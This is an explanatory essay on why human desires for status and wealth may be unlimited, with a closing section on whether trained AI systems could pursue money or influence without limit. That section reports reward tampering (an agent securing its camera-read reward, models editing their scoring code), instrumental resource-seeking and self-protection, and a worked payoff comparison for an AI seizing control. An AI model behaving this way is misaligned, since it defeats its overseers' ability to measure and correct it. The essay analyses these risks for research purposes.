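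Respect can bring these advantages without wealth. *Polygyny without wealth* reports that among the BaYaka, foragers in central Africa, men with several wives had more living children for their age, and men who were more popular in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, physically dominant men and respected men both had more children within marriage, but only respect was associated with lower child mortality. High-status men did not receive more food from others than their peers did, so extra food probably doesn't explain the difference.

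These are correlations, and good health might bring a man both respect and children. A man with many children may also gain influence through his in-laws. Von Rueden and Jaeggi's analysis covers only men, so it does not explain why women want status.

Even if rank leads to more children, people need not have inherited a desire for it. *Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth into Economic Models* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1995) describes people who get no direct satisfaction from their rank but care about it because it affects what they can consume. Such people would lose interest in rank if it stopped affecting their consumption.

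### Respect in exchange for knowledge

In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) propose that people give respect freely because it gets them access to people worth copying. A young hunter learns more by copying the best hunter in camp than by copying someone at random. He flatters and defers to the expert to get close enough to watch and ask questions. Selection therefore favours learners who can recognize successful people and ingratiate themselves with them.

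The theory explains why people want respect, which brings favours, but it gives no obvious reason to want an unlimited amount. A hunter might gain from a third apprentice, but fifty would scare off the game. The theory better explains why people want more respect than others have. If learners can choose whom to follow, the second-best hunter may attract few followers, however skilled he is.

### Why selection might favour relative valuation

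People can also learn from how well others are doing. In *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects*, Samuelson (2004) models an environment in which selection makes people care about what others consume because they know too little about their surroundings. If a woman's neighbours are eating more than she is, there may be more food around than she thought, and wanting to keep up with them leads her to look for it.

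A neighbour's lottery prize contains no such information, yet people living next door to Dutch lottery winners bought more cars. The theory could still be right, because a desire that evolved where neighbours' gains were usually informative could persist where they are not.

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) derive relative valuation from limits on perception. In their model, happiness guides choices but can only range from 0 to 1, and a person cannot distinguish two options whose expected happiness differs by less than a small amount, ε. Selection favours the link between results and happiness that makes the best option easiest to tell apart from slightly worse ones.

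Suppose a forager is choosing between two trees. If V(y) is her happiness after collecting y kilograms of fruit, the difference she has to notice is

∫ V(y) × [f(y | better tree) − f(y | worse tree)] dy

where f is the probability density of each harvest. To make this as large as possible, V should be 1 for every harvest that is more likely from the better tree and 0 for every harvest that is more likely from the worse one. In the model, the two density curves cross only once, between the average harvests, so happiness should jump from 0 to 1 at that point. As ε shrinks, the point moves to the average harvest from the best available choice.

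In the table, the better tree yields 10 kg on average and the worse one 9 kg, with both yields normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 kg.

| How happiness depends on the harvest | Expected happiness, better tree | Expected happiness, worse tree | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises evenly from 0 at 0 kg to 1 at 100 kg | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Jumps from 0 to 1 at 9.5 kg | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
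| Jumps from 0 to 1 at 20 kg | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If she can't notice differences below 0.05, only the jump at 9.5 kg helps her choose. In a good season, when the trees yield 20 kg and 19 kg, even that jump doesn't help, because either tree will almost certainly make her happy. To keep helping her choose, the benchmark has to move with her opportunities.

Her own last harvest is a good guide if conditions change slowly, and her neighbours' harvests help if everyone shares the same weather. In one of Rayo and Becker's examples, the best benchmark combines them:

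benchmark = own last result + neighbours' average now − neighbours' last average

Suppose she collected 10 kg last time, and her neighbours' average has since risen from 12 kg to 15 kg. Her benchmark is now 13 kg, so a harvest of 12 kg disappoints her even though it is better than her last one. If everyone gets the same again next time, her benchmark falls to 12 kg and she is content. The model implies that people get used to having richer neighbours, whereas in the usual formula for relative income, being behind lowers satisfaction for as long as it lasts.

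The moving benchmark explains why satisfaction fades, but the model rests on the assumptions that more output is always better for reproduction and that people can discard any surplus. These assumptions rule out a set point, so the model cannot explain why people stop wanting more food at some point but keep wanting more money.

Robson and Robalino describe a related model in which the brain sorts outcomes into a limited number of levels. With a single boundary between good and bad, a person choosing between two random outcomes makes the fewest mistakes if the boundary is at the median, in which case she picks the worse outcome 25 per cent of the time. With nine boundaries, each a tenth of the distribution apart, she does so only 5 per cent of the time. As the number of boundaries grows, the value of an outcome becomes its percentile rank among the outcomes she usually meets.

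In this model, the boundaries shift gradually towards recent outcomes. If a person's income rises steadily, the boundaries lag behind it, so her pay keeps looking good compared with the recent past. She will therefore prefer a rising income to a constant one and have reason to want it to keep growing. Robson and Robalino cite research on intercity bus drivers, whose wages rise with length of service although they seem to have little room to improve at the job. This fits the model, but employers may have other reasons for rewarding long service.

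### Simulated learners that are never content

*The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) tested whether comparison and habituation help a simple computer program learn. The program moved around a grid looking for food, which gave a reward of 1, while most other squares gave 0. Its learning signal was a weighted sum of three parts: the reward itself, the reward minus what the program had learned to expect from that move, and the reward minus a fixed aspiration level. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that produced the highest total of actual rewards. The table gives average totals for different versions of the program. Lifetimes varied, so totals are comparable only within a row.

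| Environment | Reward only | Minus expectation | Minus aspiration | Both comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small grid, program can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, program moved away after each find | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food changes place | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, program moved away after each find | low | low | 103 | 130 |

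Aspiration helped because it made the program explore. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square scores −0.95, so the program chooses squares it has not visited. Without an aspiration level, visited and unvisited empty squares both score 0, and the program moves at random. Comparison also helped when the food moved. In a simplified version, a program that learned from reward alone assigned the food square a value of up to 100 and was slow to leave after the food had gone. With an aspiration level, the value rose only to about 5 and fell quickly.

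An aspiration level that was too high made the program rate every square as bad and take poor routes, while a low one let it rate empty squares as good enough. In the large grid, even with the best fixed level, the program went back to a place with no food nearby each time it found food, and it came to value such places so negatively that it sometimes avoided the food. In one case it took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Adding expectations prevented this, and so did lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through the program's lifetime. When many options were nearly equal, comparison also left the program dissatisfied without improving its results.

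The simulations suggest that some dissatisfaction is useful to a learner that doesn't yet know where the best rewards are. But Dubey and colleagues chose the aspiration levels by trial and error for each environment, and people may have no comparable way to set theirs. The food also never lost its value, however much the program had collected. So the simulations, like Rayo and Becker's model, show how discontent can help with an open-ended task but don't explain why the task is open-ended.

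### Limited wants among foragers

Coins are only about 2,600 years old, probably too recent for natural selection to have produced a dedicated desire for money. People must either learn to want it or want it because of older motives, such as the desire for respect. If they learn to want endless wealth, people in societies with little to accumulate should have more limited wants.

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in *Stone Age Economics* (1972) that foragers were affluent because they wanted little and could easily get it. People who frequently move camp have to carry everything they own, so extra possessions are a burden. He relied partly on Richard Lee's research among the !Kung of southern Africa, who seemed to spend only two or three days a week getting food. Critics replied that the working week came to about forty hours once cooking and toolmaking were included. David Kaplan's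 *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000) also pointed to hunger and high child mortality.

The way foragers live might also reflect limited opportunities rather than limited wants. A hunter who has to share his meat has little to gain from killing a second antelope. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that members of mobile foraging groups band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, which suggests that some people want to dominate. Some settled foragers on the west coast of North America, by contrast, had chiefs and more men with several wives. Across western North America, such marriages were associated with private control of resources such as fishing sites. Foragers can therefore become quite unequal when they have resources to own and defend.

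*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with incomes close to zero* (Galbraith et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,966 people in Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites around the world. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, although most of the sites had very low cash incomes. Some communities scored above 8, as high as rich countries. This is good evidence that people can be satisfied with their lives on very little money, though the question may not mean quite the same thing in every language. But it does not show that they would refuse more money or not work for it, so it supports Sahlins's claim about wants only indirectly.

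### What genes can specify

Researchers also disagree about whether genes could produce a desire for something as abstract as admiration. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who study how to align AI systems with human values, argue in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) that people learn most of their values from simple reward circuits. Genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue. But each child has to learn the concept of being admired, and the brain cells that represent it may differ from person to person, so genes cannot simply attach a reward to it.

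In their view, a child might come to value approval because it often precedes food, comfort or play. This resembles conditioned reinforcement, but the learned value then influences what the child does next, and so which rewards she receives. A girl who enjoys praise for her drawings may draw more, receive more praise and come to care a great deal about it.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks people have an innate drive to be liked or admired. He agrees that much of the brain learns from scratch, but argues that circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem make social experiences rewarding in themselves. These circuits could respond to simple signs, perhaps another person's gaze or tone of voice, without needing to identify the concept of admiration. The rest of the brain could then learn which thoughts and situations predict the response, so someone alone might feel proud when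 imagining applause.

The two positions overlap, because Turner and Pope could accept that a smile is innately rewarding, and Byrnes's account needs learning to explain how that reward leads people to want a Nobel Prize. They differ mainly over how much of the mechanism behind social desires is innate. Whether the desire for approval is innate or learned doesn't determine whether it has a satiation point, since an hour with friends could satisfy an innate desire and a learned one could last for life.

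### Observations that would separate the accounts

Rigoli cites evidence that very young children in every culture studied seek bonding, shared attention and collaboration with adults. This supports the idea that children have innate social motives, but it does not show that they innately want to be admired, or to be admired more than other children. Studies of whether toddlers try to outrank one another before learning that higher rank brings benefits would be more informative. Researchers would also have to test whether children value approval from someone who has never given them anything else, because the people who praise a baby usually also feed it.

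If the desire for rank is inherited, people in societies that do not store goods should still compete over hunting, storytelling or healing. Finding that they had no wish to outdo one another at anything would be strong evidence against an inherited desire. A lack of open competition would be weaker evidence, because people may hide ambitions that their neighbours would punish. Researchers would need to ask people about their ambitions privately, or observe how they act when they can gain respect without provoking others.

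The amount of money people said they wanted in Bain and Bongiorno's imaginary lottery varied widely between countries, which suggests that culture strongly affects the answer. But an inherited desire for rank could produce the same variation if money brings more respect in some countries than in others. A better test would measure the desire to outrank others in whatever each society admires, and see whether it varies as much as the desire for money.

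Researchers could study how wants change in communities that are just beginning to use money. Tsimane villages differ in their distance from the market town, and von Rueden and Jaeggi report that this distance is related to whether politically influential men have more children. Before a road arrives, researchers could ask villagers how much money and how many possessions they want, then ask the same people again several years later. If their targets rose with their incomes, learning would be the most likely cause, since genes cannot change that quickly. If they already wanted far more than they owned before the road arrived, the market would only have given them a way to get it.

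## What carries over to trained AI systems

AI systems don't eat and have no ancestors who competed for mates, so many explanations of human wants do not apply to them directly. They could still come to pursue money or influence without limit in three ways. A language model might copy this behavior from the people whose writing it learned from. The rewards developers use in training might produce it. Or a system might pursue money and influence because they help with almost any goal.

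### Imitating people who compare

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a large amount of text. Much of that text comes from people who compare salaries and worry about what others think of them, so a model could pick up human ways of valuing things without having any needs or rivals.

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025), in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models judge rewards relative to the alternatives, as people do. They gave four models five tasks adapted from human experiments. One task used four fixed pairs of slot machines. A model repeatedly chose between the two machines in a pair, and the prompt listed what both had paid in every earlier round. The model then chose between machines from different pairs. One machine paid $18 on average and was the better of its pair, while another paid $33 on average and was the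 worse of its pair. When the prompt also compared the two payments in each earlier round, three of the four models chose the $18 machine far more often than the $33 machine.

Across all the tasks, these comparisons raised accuracy within the original pairs from 75 to 82 per cent but lowered it for new combinations from 77 to 73 per cent. Hayes and colleagues could explain most of the choices with a mixture of relative and absolute value. The average weight on relative value was 11 per cent without the comparisons and 26 per cent with them. Payments in the slot-machine task ranged from about $12 to $39. On that scale, an $18 winner looks better than a $21 loser if relative value has a weight of just over 10 per cent, but the same $18 winner looks better than a $33 loser only if the weight is about 36 per cent or more. The three models must therefore have relied on relative value much more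 in this task than the average suggests.

GPT-4 was the most accurate model on new combinations but also had the strongest bias overall. In a version with only two pairs, it chose a $21 machine over an $18 one just once in 57 attempts. It could have avoided the mistake by averaging the payments in the prompt, whereas people in these experiments have to remember them. In earlier work by the same group, telling models to estimate the expected payments before choosing almost eliminated the bias.

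Gemma-7b, a model trained only to predict text, chose the relatively better machine 91 per cent of the time when the prompt included comparisons. A perfect player would have done so 62.5 per cent of the time. Without the comparisons, the model did so 61 per cent of the time, so by this measure the bias disappeared. Training a model to predict text therefore seems to be enough to produce the bias, though the model may simply be continuing a text that keeps naming the same machine as the winner, rather than imitating how people value things.

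Hayes and colleagues ran the main experiments in early 2024, on models that developers have since replaced. They also told the models to maximize payoffs, and the models could not buy anything with the dollars. The results therefore show how models compare rewards, but they do not show that models want money.

### Tests of rank and preference

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rate the sentiment of film reviews, see each other's ratings and revise their own. He introduced one copy as a senior expert and team leader, and the other as a junior trainee. The junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59 per cent of trials and the senior in 24 per cent.

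Ability affected deference more than titles did when Barkett paired GPT-4.1-nano with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The weaker model deferred in 78 per cent of trials whatever its title, and when it had the senior title, both models deferred about equally often. Barkett warns that models might seek status, but he measured how readily they defer, which is often sensible when the other party is described as an expert. A researcher could test whether a model wants status by offering it the senior title on the condition that its work would suffer, and seeing whether it accepts.

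The most direct tests of preference make models do the tasks they choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offering twenty models pairs of tasks. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting a list alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

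Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain such preferences, because developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But people seldom write about wanting such work, so imitation of human writing could explain the result. The models also tended to avoid tasks from real estate, retail and finance, though this is little evidence about whether they desire money, because none of the options offered money, power or status.

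Wang and colleagues cite a study by Buchanan and Foster (2026) in which every model tested was averse to risk in economic settings, though to different degrees. Risk aversion suggests that each extra dollar counts for less, but it doesn't suggest that the models would ever have enough. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' economic preferences changed with how the options were presented, so a satiation point found with one wording might not hold with another.

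A model may also rank outcomes consistently without working to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The researchers could use some of a model's choices to predict the others with 94 per cent accuracy on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition, and other models judged the work without knowing which outcome the prompt had named.

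| What the prompt changed | How often judges preferred the first version |
| --- | --- |
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51% |
| A plea to work hard instead of no plea | 77% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 41% |

Pleading with the models to try harder improved their work, so they were able to do better, but the prospect of an outcome they ranked highly made no detectable difference. In the terms used earlier for people, these models had preferences when choosing but showed no sign of wanting. However, they may not have believed in the sponsor, and none of the outcomes benefited the models themselves.

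The effect of the word "world-class" suggests a limit to the analogy with people. A person's ambition usually persists across situations, but a language model can write as a miser or a monk depending on the prompt, and it can imitate a successful writer without caring about success. Imitation could still matter, because a model playing an ambitious trader might make the same trades as one that wanted the money.

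### Reward as a signal and as a goal

Developers also train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which they score a system's attempts at a task and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. As Yoshida and colleagues point out, standard reinforcement learning leaves the designer to decide what counts as a reward. The learner has no internal need that can be satisfied. If a program earns one point for each apple it collects, the thousandth apple is worth as much as the first, and its total keeps growing as long as it finds apples. Discounting future rewards limits the value of a steady stream of rewards but doesn't create a satiation point. With a discount factor of 0.9, one point per step forever is worth 10 points now, but two points per step is worth 20.

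Unlike human wants that seem to have no satiation point, many training signals have a maximum. A coding model might score 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails, so it can't score any higher on that task once the tests pass.

Researchers disagree about whether a trained system would want reward at all. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable agent probably would. They imagine a camera that reads a number between 0 and 1 from a screen and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent cannot tell from experience whether its reward depends on the number on the screen or on whatever the camera sees. It could test this by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. If that worked, it would have reason to keep the card there and stop anyone from removing it. The reward could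 never exceed 1, yet the agent might keep using resources to make that reward more secure.

Alex Turner takes the opposite view in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever processes led to it, much as Skinner's reinforcers strengthen behaviour, and that the system does not necessarily come to want reward itself. A program rewarded for collecting apples might seek apples and ignore a chance to change its score. Similarly, people can foresee that a drug would be intensely rewarding and avoid it for that reason.

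An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2021) supports Turner's distinction. They trained a program on levels of a video game in which a coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It had been rewarded for reaching the coin but had learned to go right. Cohen and his co-authors could reply that this program had no model of how its reward was produced, and that their argument is about agents that have one.

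Evidence from more capable systems fits both views. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that some advanced models had tampered with the code that scored them instead of doing the task properly. The models may have been pursuing a high score, or repeating a trick that training had reinforced. A better test would give a model a way to raise its score that was unlike anything that had worked in training, and check whether the model used it at the expense of the user's task.

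If Turner is correct, an unlimited reward need not produce an unlimited want. A program that has learned to run to the right, for example, would have nothing left to do when it reached the wall. But a learned want might last longer in an AI system than in an animal, which can unlearn its attachment to a cue. If developers stop training a model once they release it, the model cannot unlearn the want, though new information in a prompt may still change what it does.

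### Resources that serve almost any goal

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A system designed to prove theorems and one designed to make paperclips could both benefit from more computers and from money to buy them.

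Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about why AI systems might seek resources resembles the explanation of money as a generalized reinforcer. But money serves many needs of one person, whereas their argument covers many possible systems, each of which might have a single goal. It also assumes that a system values a resource for its current usefulness, while an animal may go on valuing a token because of what it used to bring. A system that seeks resources only as a means to its goal should therefore stop seeking them once that goal is fully secure.

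But a system may never be sure that it has achieved its goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an AI system whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It might make them and then keep counting, because it can never be completely certain that it has the right number. Suppose success is worth 100 to the system, the chance that it has failed starts at 8 per cent, and each check halves that chance.

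| Checks so far | Chance of failure | Gain from one more check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8% | 4 |
| 1 | 4% | 2 |
| 2 | 2% | 1 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.008% | 0.004 |

If a check subtracts nothing from the system's total, the system never has a reason to stop, even though all the checks together can add no more than 8. If each check subtracts 0.8, the system stops after three. So a small deduction is enough to give the desire for resources a stopping point, if the system counts what its checks use up. It might count its own time but ignore the electricity that other people have to do without.

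Hobbes made much the same point about people who seek power to protect what they have. But people get tired and have other things to do. A system with one goal and no competing uses for its time might keep going for a gain no person would bother with.

### Keeping quantities within limits

In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models respect limits they have been told about. They ran each task ten times on each of two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, for 100 steps each time. At every step, the model saw the current quantities, its separate rewards and penalties, and the full history, then replied with one or two numbers.

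| Task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Harvest a resource that regrows | GPT-4o mini tended to take too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| Keep one quantity near a target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both models sometimes pushed one far above its target |
| Build up two totals with diminishing returns | Both models tended to build up one and neglect the other |

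In one run of the third task, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps. It then added to one of them at almost every step and finished 227 units above the target. In another run, it finished almost 11,000 units above. Near the end of that run, it took 325 units in one step, which gained it 325 points but lost it about 110,000 through the penalty for excess.

In the fourth task, the model could add up to ten units per step to two totals, and its reward grew with the logarithm of each. Claude 3.5 Haiku finished one run with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its last ten units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned about 6.3 if added to the smaller total. It also received a large penalty for the imbalance. A hint to keep the totals balanced improved performance, but some runs still failed.

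Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to an optimizer that pursues one objective at the expense of everything else. They suggest several possible causes, including tendencies to fall back on maximizing and to copy recent actions. Copying fits some of the details better than maximizing does. In the run that ended almost 11,000 units too high, the model's choices often rose by five at a time, from 15, 20 and 25 to 315, 320 and 325, as if it were continuing a number series. In the harvesting task, GPT-4o mini repeated the sequence 2, 3, 4 for many steps and left much of the resource unused, whereas a model maximizing its harvest would have taken more.

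Researchers could test this explanation by removing the history from the prompt, since Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the tasks are simple enough to do without it. If the failures disappeared, copying would be the likely cause. The rewards may also have encouraged excess. Models earned points for every unit they consumed, even above the target. The penalties were much larger, but a model that ignored them would have consumed more.

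Pihlakas and Kuriakose inspected the runs by hand and published the raw data and examples of the failures, but no failure rates. Their results show that these two models could lose track of a limit they had respected earlier, but not how often this happens or whether newer models do it. The models succeeded when they had only one target, which shows that they could follow a single set point.

### Agents with built-in set points

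Developers can instead build a set point into the reward. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulated agents that learned to move their bodies with such a reward, because they had to reach food to keep their energy at the right level. Researchers have since trained such agents on camera images and used the method in real robots. In a version by Dulberg and colleagues (2023), each need has its own learner, and the learners compete over what the agent does next. This arrangement helped agents explore and adapt in complex environments, and might make them less likely to neglect a need the way the models in BioBlue did.

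A set point limits how much an agent needs but does not make it share the surplus. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents, only one of which could reach food. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10 per cent chance of falling at every step. The agent with access to food could eat it, which guaranteed that its own energy would be high, or pass it to its partner. It rarely passed any, even when it could see that its partner was hungry.

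The agent kept eating when its energy was already high because eating protected it against a later drop in energy. Overeating did no harm in this simulation. Even if the agent had had a real set point for food, it would have had a reason to keep any surplus it could store.

Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, so that the partner's hunger counted against the agent. In their formula, low energy is 2.94 units worse than high energy. If the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low, passing the food risks an average loss of 0.29 at the next step but removes 1.47 units of drive, half of that difference. Agents trained this way passed food, and those that could also see their partner's energy learned to pass it mainly when the partner needed it. The agents became generous because their reward included another's need, since having a limited need of their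 own had not been enough.

### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

Some researchers hope that people could cooperate with AI systems by giving them what they want, and Wang and colleagues mention trade with them as one reason to study models' preferences. Trade would be much easier if the systems wanted things that are cheap to provide.

Suppose a system values any outcome at no more than 100, and people offer it a payment that it values at 90. Seizing control would be worth 100 to it if the attempt succeeded and nothing if it failed, so it should accept the payment unless its chance of success is above 90 per cent. Suppose another system values resources in proportion to their amount, with no upper limit, and control would be worth 1 million to it. Even a 1 per cent chance of success would be worth 10,000, over a hundred times as much as the payment.

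The arrangement depends on the first system trusting people to pay. If it thinks there is only an even chance that they will, the offer is worth 45 to it, and it would do better to seize control if its chance of success were 50 per cent. People would also have to know everything the system wants, because a single unlimited goal among many limited ones would leave it with a use for more resources. Zhou and Ackerman's results also raise the problem that a model's stated preferences may not influence its behaviour.

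Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training language models with logarithmic rewards, rewards with set points, or both, so that balancing several objectives becomes the best strategy. Only the set points would give the reward a satiation point. If Turner is right about reward, the trained system might not adopt them as its own targets.

A system may also stop being useful once it has reached a limited goal. Its developers could give it a new limited goal for each task, as an employer pays a worker by the day, but they would then have to make sure that it didn't use one task to secure the goals of later ones. A system with a limited goal might even build another system with an unlimited one, if that seemed an easy way to finish its task. To prevent this, the developers would have to limit how the system pursues its goal as well as the goal itself.
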